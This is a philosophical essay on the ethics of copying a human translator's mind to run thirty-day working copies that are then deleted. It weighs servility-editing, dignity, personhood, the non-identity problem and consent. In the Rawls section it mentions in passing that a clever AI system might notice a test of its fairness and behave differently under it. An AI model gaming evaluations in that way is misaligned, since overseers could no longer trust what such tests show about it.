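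Easy-going people are not necessarily servile. A company that screened for cheerfulness might get copies who would happily translate all day but refuse to work if the company mistreated them. By Schwitzgebel's standard, there is nothing wrong with their characters. The other company's humiliating test shows that it is selecting for servility, because the people who pass are those who put up with mistreatment.

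The company can also choose when to scan. Emma's engineers discovered that she did bureaucratic work best when she believed she had just woken from a nap and was starting work after a nice vacation, so they kept returning her to states like that. Our company could scan the translator on her first morning back from a real holiday. Each copy would start with the goodwill she felt that morning, and the company would delete the copy on the thirtieth day, perhaps before the goodwill had worn off. If a copy did come to resent the job, the next one would start from the same scan and know nothing about that resentment.

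Chomanski asked why Sun Probe couldn't reflect on its values during its life. It could, but it would have only three days. The copies have thirty days, and they might spend the first few getting used to what has happened. The company doesn't need to hard-wire a desire to serve if it can delete every copy before she has had time to lose that desire. This is also true of faithful copies, so even the company that changes nothing and picks only for skill has some control over what its workers will want.

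### Edited copies

The last option is for the company to change the scan before waking the copies, so that they care more about deadlines and less about the sister.

Bales's argument from the manner of creation now applies without qualification, since the copy cares so much about deadlines only because that suits the company. It is less clear what Petersen's view implies. If the company edits a copy who is already awake, and she would have objected, it does what he called uncontroversially wrong. But if it edits the stored scan before anyone has run it, the company can say that it hasn't changed anyone, since the translator went home as she was and the copy has cared about deadlines for as long as she has existed. On Petersen's wording, the copy came into being "with the servile desires intact", so she would seem to count as made from scratch.

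That can't be quite right, because the company started with someone's character. Chomanski was lenient with programmers because a blank mind has no values to override. People who edit a scan find a complete set of values, formed over decades without their help, and remove the ones that get in the way. Admittedly, a file doesn't yet contain anyone who could be wronged, unlike the case of the student with the pill in her water. So editing a scan falls somewhere between drugging the student and programming a blank mind.

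The copy's position suggests that it is closer to the drugging. She remembers years of closeness with her sister but doesn't much care whether they ever speak again. If she notices, she can complain, as Petersen's laundry-lover never could, that somebody took away something she remembers valuing. The company could prevent the complaint by editing her memories too, or by making the indifference feel like her own considered view, as Emma's engineers would have done. But then it would also have deceived her about her own life.

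The company might keep editing the translator until only her languages and an overwhelming wish to use them remained. It would then have built a willing servant in Bales's sense, and his dispute with Petersen would apply to her much as it does to a robot. Lighter edits raise the newer problem, because they leave a recognisable person with parts of her missing.

Some edits would be kind, such as removing the translator's migraines. Bales's remark about creators who have a creature's flourishing in mind suggests a rough test, which is whether the company would make the change for her sake even if it gained nothing. The test is hardest to apply to her dread of being deleted on the thirtieth day. Without that dread, a copy would have a much more pleasant month, and someone who judged only by how the month felt would have to recommend the edit. The edit would also be very convenient for the company.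 Schwitzgebel and Garza would presumably say that it makes her more like the cow, since she would no longer see that her life is worth more than a month of translations. That seems right, at least while the company could keep her running and has chosen not to.

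## Whether a copied mind has the dignity that cloning law protects

So far we have assumed that the translator's copies are persons. Many people would reject that assumption because the copies run on a computer. If they are right, the copies are software that the company owns and may edit or delete as it likes, though the original translator might still have a complaint about the scan.

### What the law means by a human being

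The European cloning ban does not cover copied minds, because they have no nuclear genes to share with anyone. The Council of Europe's commentary names the methods that the ban covers, embryo splitting and nuclear transfer, and neither produces a mind on a computer. Since each country defines "human being" for itself, a parliament could in principle declare that brain emulations are human beings, but the ban still would not cover them.

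The drafters defined sameness narrowly, by genes. They allowed for the small mutations that build up as a body develops, and added that they meant no discrimination against natural twins. The ban would therefore cover a baby with the translator's genes but not a thousand copies of her mind, even though the copies would remember her childhood.

The parent convention might protect the copies a little more. Its first article requires states to protect the dignity and identity of all human beings, whatever their genes, in the application of biology and medicine. A country that counted emulations as human beings might therefore have to regulate the scan. It is less clear that the convention would govern the company's later use of the copies, which looks more like employment than medicine.

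By contrast, since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance, according to *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026). Whether the bills would cover a brain emulation depends on their wording, and I doubt many of the drafters had one in mind.

Kant instead based dignity on autonomy, a rational being's capacity to govern itself by moral law, which he called "the ground of the dignity of a human and of every rational nature." On this view, rational beings who aren't human can have dignity too. Axel Kahn had to extend Kant's rule from persons to human life in general to make it cover embryos. Whether dignity depends on being human or on being rational hardly matters for a cloned child, who would be human and would grow up to reason. But it matters for a five-day-old embryo, which is human but can't reason, and for the translator's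 copy, which can apparently reason but may not be human.

### Members of the human species

On the simplest view, all human beings have dignity and nothing else does. This view is attractive because no human being has to qualify for dignity, so a newborn and a man in a coma have it as fully as a judge does. Anyone who bases dignity on an ability has to explain why people who lack that ability still have dignity.

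Pope Leo XIV has been the most prominent recent opponent of treating machines as persons. His first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He returned to the subject in an address on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). According to AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), he warned against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights, and said that their developers should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. The headline of InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying that machines are instruments, not persons.

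*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), an attendee's account, quotes the Pope's view that the decisive question about AI is "What purpose should it serve?" That is a sensible question about an instrument, but opponents of cloning thought nobody should settle it in advance about a person. It therefore matters a great deal whether a copied mind is an instrument or a person.

The Pope's reasons rest partly on what AI systems can't do, not on species alone. In a passage that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite, the encyclical says AI systems lack consciousness, and also lack a moral conscience because they "do not judge good and evil" or bear responsibility for consequences. That may be true of every current system, but a faithful emulation of the translator would judge good and evil much as she does. A Catholic who wanted to exclude the emulation too would need a further premise. Traditional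 Catholic philosophy can supply one, since it treats the soul as what makes a living human body alive, and the emulation has no living body.

The worry about responsibility is reasonable but has little to do with dignity. If the copies were legal persons, the company might try to blame one of them for a bad translation that it had given her no time to check. But human translators are persons too, and courts still hold their employers responsible.

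On a strict species view, neither a brain emulation nor a duplicated AI system has this dignity, whatever it can think or feel. This conclusion is much easier to accept for the AI system, because the system it was copied from wasn't human either.

### Beings that can feel

Most of the debate about the moral status of AI has been about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience is slightly narrower than consciousness, because a being could in theory be aware of things without feeling good or bad about any of them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write that both sides of the debate start from sentience. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, so computation alone won't produce it.

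If Seth is right, the copy feels nothing, however vividly she describes her dread of the thirtieth day. But if the right organisation in any material is enough for consciousness, she dreads it as much as the original would. Nobody can therefore apply the sentience view to an emulation until somebody settles what consciousness requires, and Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that anybody will. He writes that "all is fog" on this subject and recommends building only AI systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not. An emulation would be unlikely to meet that condition.

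It is probably harder to know whether a duplicated AI system feels anything than whether the emulation of the translator's brain does. A system trained on human writing may describe dread because people often do, so its words are weak evidence that it feels any. The emulation describes dread because it does what the translator's brain would do. Someone who believes the translator therefore has some reason to believe the emulation, unless they think feeling requires living tissue.

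It is also unclear how much protection sentience would give the copies. Nearly everyone agrees that pigs are sentient but, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark, this does little to protect them. A being that can suffer has a claim to have its suffering counted. Dignity in Kant's sense is supposed to give stronger protection, since no amount of benefit to others can outweigh it. Some Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard, hold that all sentient animals are ends in themselves, but most people who want to give the copies more protection than a pig gets would probably point to something else about them, such as their ability to think about how they should live.

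### Beings with the powers of a citizen

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that ability is what matters, and that a being could have it without feeling anything at all. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who wanted a conception of the person that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls held that someone is a full and equal member of society if, and only if, they have two "moral powers":

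1. A capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and acting from them.
2. A capacity for a conception of the good, which means forming, revising and pursuing a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

Rawls's definition doesn't mention sentience, but he might have thought it too obvious to mention, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar examine each power in turn.

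Rawls's sense of justice requires citizens to act *from* the principles of justice, rather than merely in line with them, and it is hard to see what the difference could be in a system with no inner life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls cared about the difference because he was worried about citizens who keep the rules while it suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. These citizens are unreliable because of what they would do in other circumstances, and a system without feelings could be disposed to keep the rules in all circumstances. One could test this by checking whether a system applies the same principles in the majority as in the minority, though a clever system might notice the test. Kant thought that people can't be certain of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand more certainty about a machine's.

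Whether such a system can have a conception of the good is a harder question. A sceptic can say that nothing is good or bad *for* a system that feels nothing, just as a profit isn't good for the spreadsheet that shows it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply by citing an artist who is devoted to the work and doesn't care whether it brings happiness. Rawls would have counted that devotion as a conception of the good. He also denied that people who want things more intensely have stronger claims on society. So if a system can set itself a goal, reconsider it and organise its existence around it, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason to discount the goal because the system feels nothing when it reaches it.

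They imagine a society in which such systems have worked alongside people, followed fair rules and developed projects of their own. When the proceeds are shared, the people say the systems will get nothing because they have no feelings: "you may put in but you cannot take out." The translation company treats its copies in much the same way.

This is a good argument about what a political community may demand of its members, since nobody should have to prove that they have an inner life before they can vote. It is less convincing about who can be wronged. If the company deletes an unfeeling system halfway through a project, the project has failed, but many people will find it hard to believe that anyone has lost anything. Rawls's conception was also supposed to be acceptable to all reasonable people, which looks much less likely if it gives citizenship to a program that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker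 and Lazar acknowledge that one might respond by abandoning Rawls's conception, as Lazar once suggested.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that any current AI system has the two powers. Today's systems can discuss moral philosophy at the level of a graduate student, but they apply it inconsistently, and none of them pursues a conception of the good over anything like a human lifetime. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that a system would gain these powers only if engineers deliberately built them in. So on their view, copying one of today's AI systems doesn't create a new person.

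A faithful emulation of the translator would have both moral powers on the day she woke, because the translator has them. Deleting her after thirty days would stop her from using those powers, but it would not be evidence that she lacked them. Rawls required only the capacity, not its exercise, which is how he included young children. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a system which runs for only a few minutes could be a person, since people exercise the moral powers over a lifetime, and the company might similarly object that thirty days is too short. But the copy would start with commitments that had formed over decades.

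Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't conclude that artificial persons should have exactly the rights that people have now. They ask how many votes a being should get if it can split into any number of identical duplicates and merge them again. A company that copied a scanned mind to win an election would raise the same problem, and giving each copy a vote would be a bad solution. But they think the question of votes is about what we would owe to such persons, and whether they are persons is not for us to decide.

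### A status that communities confer

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think that we decide who counts as a person. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers, often to solve a practical problem, and see no hidden fact about who really is a person. Communities have conferred such rights and duties without anyone having to show that the recipient was conscious. Maritime courts can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for damage it caused, because its owner may be impossible to reach. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

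Communities can also assign the rights and duties of personhood separately. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be no one left to sue, so it could be useful to make the system itself liable without giving it a vote.

In another of their examples, a family spends decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. Her great-grandchildren might regard it as an ancestor and feel obliged to look after it. This AI is a digital duplicate. Anyone who bases dignity on feeling or moral agency would need to know whether it has either before treating it as equal in dignity to an emulation of the grandmother's brain. On the pragmatic view, the family might have equally good reasons to protect both.

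Leibo and colleagues' approach would let a legislature protect copied minds, or deny them protection, without waiting for a theory of consciousness. If the translation industry were important enough, a government might find it useful to make copies liable for their mistakes but give them no right to resign. Leibo and colleagues could object that this is a terrible way to live together, but not that the government was mistaken about what the copies are.

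Slavery raises the same difficulty. Slaveholding societies withheld most of the bundle from some human beings and found it useful to do so. A pragmatist can condemn that and campaign to end it, but most of us also want to say that the slaveholders were mistaken about the people they owned. Kant's idea of dignity is meant to rule out this kind of decision, however useful a community finds it. The pragmatic view is therefore a poor replacement for dignity, although it describes well how law assigns personhood, including the Protocol's decision to leave the definition of "human being" to each country.

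### The original and the copy

Several years before their work on self-respect in AI design, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, offered an argument that doesn't require anyone to choose a theory of dignity first:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, there must be some relevant difference between them.
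2. There are possible AIs that don't differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. So there are possible AIs that deserve the same sort of moral consideration as human beings.

The conclusion is deliberately weak, since it implies nothing about any existing AI system. But the argument also requires anyone who wants to treat two beings differently to name a difference that justifies it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think only psychological and social differences can count directly, meaning differences in how a being thinks and feels and how it is related to others. On their view, the material a being is made of matters only if it affects these.

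Someone who denies that a duplicated AI system has dignity can meet this challenge fairly easily by saying that neither the original nor the copy is conscious, or that neither has a settled view of how to live. Either answer is consistent because it treats the original and the copy alike.

That reply doesn't work for an emulation, because the original is a human being whose dignity nobody disputes. The company has tried to reproduce whatever about the translator's mind gives her dignity, along with the causes of her behaviour. A poor emulation might lack the part that matters, but if the emulation is good, anyone who grants dignity to the translator and denies it to the copy has to find some other difference between them.

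The most obvious reason to deny a copied mind dignity is that it lacks a human body. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask us to imagine that surgeons replace a damaged part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology in exactly the same way. This would no more reduce her moral status than an artificial leg would. The surgeons could then replace other parts, one at a time, until none of the original brain was left. It is hard to say which operation would have taken away her dignity. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that the argument assumes her consciousness survives all this, and Seth would probably disagree. But someone who thinks that only species membership matters can't rely on Seth's objection. If she did leave the species, they would have to say that she lost her dignity while thinking and feeling just as she had before.

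The copy's origin is no better a reason to deny her dignity. A company made her, but the later opponents of cloning insisted that clones would have the same dignity as everybody else, even though somebody had made them to a pattern. If being made doesn't deprive a clone of dignity, it is hard to see why it should deprive a copy.

Social differences seem to give the company a better argument, since Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that relationships can matter directly to moral status. The translator has a passport and a sister who loves her. The copy remembers both, but she has no papers, and the sister may not know that she exists. Still, a refugee without family or a passport has as much dignity as anyone else, and the company is largely responsible for the copy's isolation.

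A religious opponent might say that God gave the translator a soul but gave the copy none. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that a God who cares enough about human consciousness to give people souls might also give one to the right sort of artificial being. They add that a God who ranked one being above another with the same mind and relationships would be morally deficient, though they find this claim difficult to assess. Their reply is unlikely to persuade a believer, but a court or parliament in a country with many religions would need a reason that people of other beliefs could accept.

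That leaves consciousness, which seems to me the best candidate. If it requires living tissue, only the translator feels anything, which is clearly a relevant difference. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would still count the copy as a person, but many people would not. The view that it isn't a person is consistent, but it depends on a theory of consciousness that nobody knows how to confirm, and the company would be relying on that theory each time it deleted a copy who asked it not to.

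## Whether the purpose for which someone is made can wrong them

If the copies are persons, the company wrongs a copy when it deletes her against her will. It is harder to say whether the company had already wronged her by making her to translate for thirty days. Opponents of cloning often thought that the wrong was complete once the clone was made, before anybody had treated the clone badly. This view faces a difficulty, because the company can reply that it would not have made the copy without an order for translations, and she may well agree that a good month is better than never existing.

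### The slave child

The company relies on the non-identity problem, which is the difficulty of saying that an act wronged someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) gives an example that resembles the company's plan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it, a wealthy man pays a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused the money and still had a child, it would very probably have been a different child, conceived at a different moment from a different egg and sperm. So they don't seem to have made this child worse off. Anyone who believes, in Derek Parfit's phrase, that "what is bad must be bad for someone" seems forced to conclude that the couple did nothing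 wrong, which is very hard to accept.

Kazez (2010), in *ethics of procreation*, points out that the couple did many other things wrong, such as selling the child. The puzzle is only whether creating the child was wrong. We don't need a theory of creation to condemn selling, owning or deleting people.

The company's argument is also weaker for copies than for children. Even a split second's delay in conception would probably have produced a different child, but the scan of the translator is a file that the company can run whenever it likes. It could have started the same copy on the same machine at the same moment without setting a date for deleting her. She could therefore have existed without being given a short life, whereas parents may be able to avoid an inherited disease only by having a different child.

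The company will say, probably truthfully, that it would never have run the file on those terms. But a man who pulls a stranger out of a river and keeps him as a servant might also say he wouldn't have jumped in otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melinda Roberts argues that we should compare how well off people are with how well off they *could* have been. On that view, it doesn't matter what their makers would otherwise have done.

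Some of David Heyd's writing suggests a view more favourable to the company. If the makers could have chosen not to create someone, he seems to say, their choice to create her can't make things worse for her, even if they could have given the same person a better life. The company might then set a timer before it wakes each copy, so that nobody has to do anything to her afterwards. It would be strange if that made the company's treatment of her more acceptable. Heyd himself discusses someone who buries glass in a wood, where it may hurt a neighbour's child. If the child steps on it, it doesn't matter whether she was born before or after the glass was buried.

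In *Persons in Prospect*, David Velleman argues that our choices about resources could neither harm nor benefit future generations, even if the same people would exist whatever we did. He thinks that what matters in survival is a link through which someone can think of an earlier or later self as "me", and presumably nobody has that link with the person she would have been if history had gone differently. This argument applies poorly to a copy, because she wakes as an adult who can already look forward to the decades the company could give her.

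So the non-identity problem is a weak defense of the deletion but a stronger one of the purpose. Suppose two companies treat their copies equally well, but one made them for profit and the other out of kindness. The first company's copies are no worse off because of the profit motive, so an opponent who thinks they still have a complaint has to explain how someone can be wronged without being made worse off.

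### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

David Boonin thinks that nobody is wronged in such cases. When somebody's life goes badly, another person has usually made it worse, and he suggests that we mistakenly expect the same in the rare cases where nobody has. But philosophers have clearly understood the difference between having a bad life and being made worse off for decades, and many still think the slave child's parents did wrong.

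In James Woodward's example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent still wrongs him. Similarly, the couple violate their child's right not to be a slave, even if the child gains overall from existing.

This applies easily to the company, which makes each copy knowing that it will violate her right not to be killed. But that right concerns what happens to her after she wakes. The purpose alone would wrong her only if she had a right not to be made for such a purpose. Velleman comes closest to giving her one when he argues that everyone has a right to be created with "due consideration for his or her humanity", and that being glad to be alive does not waive it.

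Parfit doubted that an act can violate someone's right in any way that matters if that person doesn't regret it. Surgeons may open the chest of an unconscious patient who urgently needs heart surgery, and nobody thinks this wrongs him. The comparison makes the company look better than it should, because the company could ask each copy what she thinks as soon as she wakes.

The appeal to rights may also imply that too many people act wrongly. An enslaved couple with no means of escape know that any child of theirs will be born a slave, yet it seems implausible that they do wrong by having one. Hallie Liberto's account of exploitation can distinguish the two couples, because only the couple who took the $50,000 exploit their child.

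We can draw the same contrast with copies. Suppose a hospice's computers will fail in thirty days, and it runs a copy of a dying patient so that she can have one more month. Her life will be as short as that of a translator's copy, but nobody is taking advantage of her. The purpose seems to matter here. But part of the difference is in how the makers will treat their copies. The hospice would keep her running if it could, while the company could keep the translator's copy running but won't.

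Other philosophers say that an act can harm someone without making her worse off overall. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift harms the person it hits on the head, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. On this view, the copy's dread of deletion is a harm even in a month that is good overall. But a cheerful copy made for the same purpose would not have this complaint.

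In *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Hurley and Weinberg blame the non-identity problem on theories that treat every reason as a reason to bring about the best state of affairs. If each person matters morally regardless of outcomes, the victims in these cases can have a complaint of their own. In *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, Chambers also separates wronging people from harming them, but doesn't rely on rights or on the special obligations of parents.

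### The maker's reasons

Perhaps the fault is in the maker's reason for acting. *Kantian antinatalism* (Pruss, 2021) applies this idea to having children. If it is wrong to make a person for any purpose of ours, as Pruss also argued about willing servants, then it seems wrong to have children deliberately, because nobody can rationally decide to have a child without some purpose for it. Pruss found that conclusion counterintuitive and looked for a reason to have a child that didn't require a purpose for the child's existence.

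It seems easier to deny that having a purpose for someone amounts to using them *merely* as a means. Most parents have mixed motives, as Harris said. The company may not, but even a purely selfish motive is difficult to judge by Kant's rule. Cholbi (2017), in *If you had a child to make yourself happy*, calls this a tricky question for Kantians and points out that the rule is about how we treat "humanity". When the company accepts an order, the copy whose humanity it could respect or ignore doesn't exist yet. Once she wakes, the company can do either, whatever its original purpose.

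Bramble (2021), in *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-identity Problem*, argues that acts in non-identity cases are wrong only when they come from or reflect a morally dubious character trait, and not because of what they do to anyone. David Wasserman also looks at attitudes, but he thinks that a parent who never considers the difficulties an impaired child will face wrongs that child. The company's managers should therefore be ashamed of their character if Bramble is right, but they may also have wronged the copies and owe them an apology if Wasserman is right.

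To test these views, suppose the managers change their minds. On the second day they cancel the deletions, tell the copies everything and offer to keep them running for as long as they like. The copies would still have reason to be angry, because the managers had planned to kill them. Now suppose instead that the company made the copies only because it wanted translations, but always meant to let them leave and live. A copy might be hurt to learn that nobody had wanted her for her own sake, and she could reasonably resent that. But it is hard to say what the company would owe her beyond what it would have owed if it had made her out of kindness. Bales's objection to the manner of creation doesn't apply to her if she is a faithful copy, since nobody designed her desires.

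### Kant on bringing people into the world

Kant said surprisingly little about why people have children. Kant, in *The Philosophy of Law*, W. Hastie's 1887 translation of the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, instead asked what parents owe a child once they have had one. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A child is a person, and we cannot conceive of a physical process producing a free being.
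2. We should therefore think of procreation as an act by which the parents, of their own free will, bring a person into the world without that person's consent.
3. This act obliges them to make the child contented with its condition, as far as they can.
4. They may not regard the child as "a Thing of their own making", destroy it as though it were their property, or leave it to chance.

This argument does not depend on the parents' purpose. A child conceived by accident has the same claim on them as one they hoped for or one they conceived to get an heir.

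In *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016), the philosopher Heiko Puls argues that Kant meant the duty as compensation. Parents bring someone into existence on their own initiative and so create that person's need for happiness. They are therefore guilty of something and must try to make up for it. *Kantian Approaches to Human Reproduction* (Miller 2021) explains the idea with a canoeist who ignores the warnings of a friend who can't swim, heads for the worst rapids and capsizes. Anyone nearby should try to save the friend, but the canoeist also owes the friend compensation for the injuries.

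If having a child leaves the parents with guilt to make up for, it might be better not to have one. Puls thinks Kant's remarks imply arguments for antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. He draws on a passage in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* where Kant estimated that life's value, measured by happiness, is "less than zero", and asked who would want to start life over, even on a new plan of their own. Puls concludes that a being who needs happiness can't rationally want to exist again.

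But Kant also thought we could regard history as though nature had meant human beings to develop their talents over many generations, which requires people to keep having children. According to Puls, this belief about nature's purposes is why Kant's philosophy does not end in antinatalism. Miller is not convinced by the pessimism either, since many people find their lives worthwhile even when they contain more bad than good. People also rationally accept suffering for the sake of something else, as when a poor swimmer tries to rescue someone who is drowning. Miller concludes that Kant left the question open. That seems right, because even if we owe children a great deal, much more would be needed to show that we are forbidden to have them.

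### What a copier would owe

Puls's interpretation fits the company even better than it fits parents. The company has created a thousand people who each need to be happy and who all miss the same sister, and it did so to sell translations. It can't appeal to nature's purposes, because copies who live for a month and pass on nothing they learn contribute little to the development of humanity.

The duty to make the copies contented would also be heavier for the company than for parents. Kant limited the duty to what is in the parents' power, and parents can't do much about a recession or a child's bad health. The company has far more power over each copy's condition because it controls the machine she lives on. It might try to satisfy Kant's wording by editing the copies until they were contented with thirty days of life. But Kant also required parents to prepare their children to support themselves,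 which is hard to reconcile with a plan to delete the copies.

Kant thought that parents have a right to direct a child only while the child can't make proper use of its body and mind. The translator's copy can already use her mind when she wakes, so the company never acquires that right. The company also can't ask her to work off the cost of the scan, because on Kant's view everyone is born free and owes their parents gratitude, but not the cost of their upbringing.

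The company could still hire her. Kant allowed households to employ servants on fixed-term contracts, as long as either side could end the contract and the master was not the only judge of what counted as abuse. He also thought a master could fetch back a runaway servant before anyone had examined why the servant left, which few Kantians would defend today. On Kant's terms, the company could therefore employ her for thirty days, but it could not limit her life to thirty days when it could easily let her live longer.

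Kant's argument imposes demanding duties on a copier but does not clearly forbid copying, though it does count against making copies on the company's terms. In Kant's example of the false promise, the borrower takes on an obligation he does not intend to meet. The company does much the same when it creates someone whose deletion is already scheduled. However, the borrower's victim already exists when he makes the promise. The company's victim comes into existence only afterwards, and if the company then keeps her running and lets her go, it has met its obligation.

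### Making a free being

The first step of Kant's argument makes it hard to apply to copies. He said we cannot think of a free being as "produced merely by a physical process", but copying a mind seems to be just such a process, in which one machine scans a brain and another runs the file. The company could conclude that the copy isn't free, and so is merely something the company made.

By that reasoning, children wouldn't be free either, since they also come about through physical processes. Kant did not draw that conclusion. He thought the moral law proves that we are free, even though nobody can explain how a free being could have a cause. In a long note, he raised the same puzzle about God. If God created us, all our actions seem to follow from that act. Kant answered that we need only show that creating free beings involves no contradiction. He thought it seems contradictory because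 we imagine God's act as an earlier event in time.

A company can't give that answer, because it acts in time. It could run a copy twice from the same starting point, give her the same texts to translate, and watch her make the same choices. But Kant would not have taken this as proof that she lacked freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we knew enough about a man's mind and circumstances, we could calculate his future conduct as reliably as an eclipse, and he would still be free. Persuasive or not, this claim applies to the translator as much as to her copy.

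A more serious worry is that Kant seems to base the rule against owning children on the claim that nobody can make a free being. If the company has really made one, perhaps it may own her. But in the next section Kant writes that children can never be their parents' property because they are persons. That reason doesn't depend on how children come about, so it would protect the copy even if the company had built her from nothing.

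### Which objections need a wrong at creation

Harvesting people's organs, forcing them to work or deleting them against their will wrongs them, even if creating them wronged nobody. Someone can therefore oppose the company's plan without solving the non-identity problem.

The President's Council on Bioethics objected to cloning even when the parents bring the child up well, so its objection requires that they wrong the child when they choose the genes. The French ethics committee's objection also requires a wrong at creation, at least for infertile couples who love their cloned child. Habermas's objection involves both the parents' choice at the start and its effect on the clone, because the harm he expected depends on how she later sees her own life.

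If making a mind copy for a purpose can itself wrong the copy, that would matter most when the maker behaves well afterwards. The copy of the widow's husband might then have a complaint, as might a translator's copy who does a month's work, collects her wages and leaves. But the arguments for such a wrong seem weakest in these cases, because there is no violated right or planned betrayal to explain it. A government could still have good reason to ban copying for labour, because inspectors may not find out how a company treats a thousand people running on its private machines until it has deleted them.

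## Whose consent would make using a copy permissible

A company that treated its copies well could argue in its defence that they were glad to exist and that everyone involved had agreed. But the company may be using two people, the translator, whose mind it needs to make a copy, and the copy, who does the work. The translator can sign a contract before the scan, but the copy can't agree to anything until she is awake, and by then the company has already made her.

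Whether anyone's consent is enough to make using a copy permissible depends on what counts as using a person merely as a means. Kant said little about this beyond a few remarks on false promises, from which philosophers have drawn several competing accounts.

### Four accounts of merely using someone

Kant wrote that the victim of a false promise does not share the aim of the person who makes it. On the most developed version of this idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you use someone merely as a means if they cannot share the aim you are directly pursuing in using them. They cannot share it, in this sense, if they have another aim that they couldn't rationally pursue together with yours and would be unwilling to give up even if they knew what your success would bring about. For example, a patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's aim of removing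 his heart and lungs.

The same reasoning seems to imply that a tennis player acts wrongly by trying to win a tournament. Her opponent also wants to win, so he can't share her end, but she doesn't wrong him by beating him fairly.

This account is surprisingly favorable to the translation company. The company's direct end is a translated text, which a copy who likes translating can share. Deleting her conflicts with her hope of seeing her sister next month, but the company doesn't need her participation to delete her. A company that deletes a copy to free its computers is not using her at that moment, just as an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child is not using the spectator. Killing her may be worse than using her, but the end-sharing account doesn't explain why.

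The philosopher Onora O'Neill thought Kant's remarks were about possible consent. On her account, you use someone merely as a means if they cannot consent to your use of them, and they can consent only if they could prevent that use by refusing, which the victims of muggers and liars cannot do. Christine Korsgaard similarly tests whether something makes it impossible for the other person to assent to your way of acting.

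Making a copy translate whether or not she agrees fails O'Neill's test, even if she enjoys the work. So does deceiving her. The company could do this most easily by letting each copy go on believing that she is the original, working from a rented flat for a month. She might cheerfully agree to the work, but she can't refuse an arrangement she doesn't know about. The standard counterexample to O'Neill's account is a jogger who collapses unconscious in a park. The jogger can't refuse resuscitation, but surely a passer-by who provides it does nothing wrong.

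Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, focuses instead on how the user reasons. On this account, an agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if she uses him for her own ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his consent. The consent must be actual and genuine, and must cover being used in this particular way for this end.

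To show why the principle matters, Kleingeld imagines a dictator who subjects members of a persecuted group to dangerous medical experiments. One victim consents because he believes the results will help humanity. The dictator would have used him anyway, so she still uses him merely as a means. Kleingeld thinks this would be true even if, for her own amusement, she picked only willing victims.

Suppose two companies that use copies as translators ask each copy for permission. One asks because it believes it has no right to the copy's work otherwise, the other because resentful translators make mistakes. An outsider might not be able to tell the companies apart until a copy refused, but on Kleingeld's account the second uses its copies merely as means, even if they all say yes.

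Japa Pallikkathayil also offers a counterexample to Kleingeld's account. If you look out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, you are using them to decide what to wear. You haven't made this conditional on their consent, but it is hard to believe that you have wronged anybody.

Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, combined consent with shared ends. On his account, you use someone merely as a means if you can reasonably believe neither that they can consent to the use nor that they can share your end in it. A tennis opponent can't share your wish to win but can agree to play. A sister-in-law whom you mislead to keep your wife's birthday party secret can't consent, but she can share your wish for a surprise. Neither is used merely as a means. Kerstein added an exception for cases where the other person can't share your end only because they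 are using someone merely as a means. You may push one mugger into another to escape, though neither will share your end.

The hybrid account seems too lenient when the user has good evidence about somebody's values. Suppose a surgeon knows that an unconscious patient would gladly have died to save five strangers. The patient can't consent, but the surgeon reasonably believes that he can share the end, so the account doesn't rule out taking his organs without asking. A copying company would often be in a similar position. After running a few hundred copies of the same translator, it would know her attitudes very well and might conclude that it needn't ask the next copy. Kerstein offered only a sufficient condition for merely using someone, so a company that doesn't meet it may still be acting wrongly, but it would be odd if knowing people well excused the company from asking them.

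### Duties that consent does not remove

All four accounts could permit a troubling kind of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Nancy Davis in which a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and could turn it down, but many people think he would be using her merely as a means.

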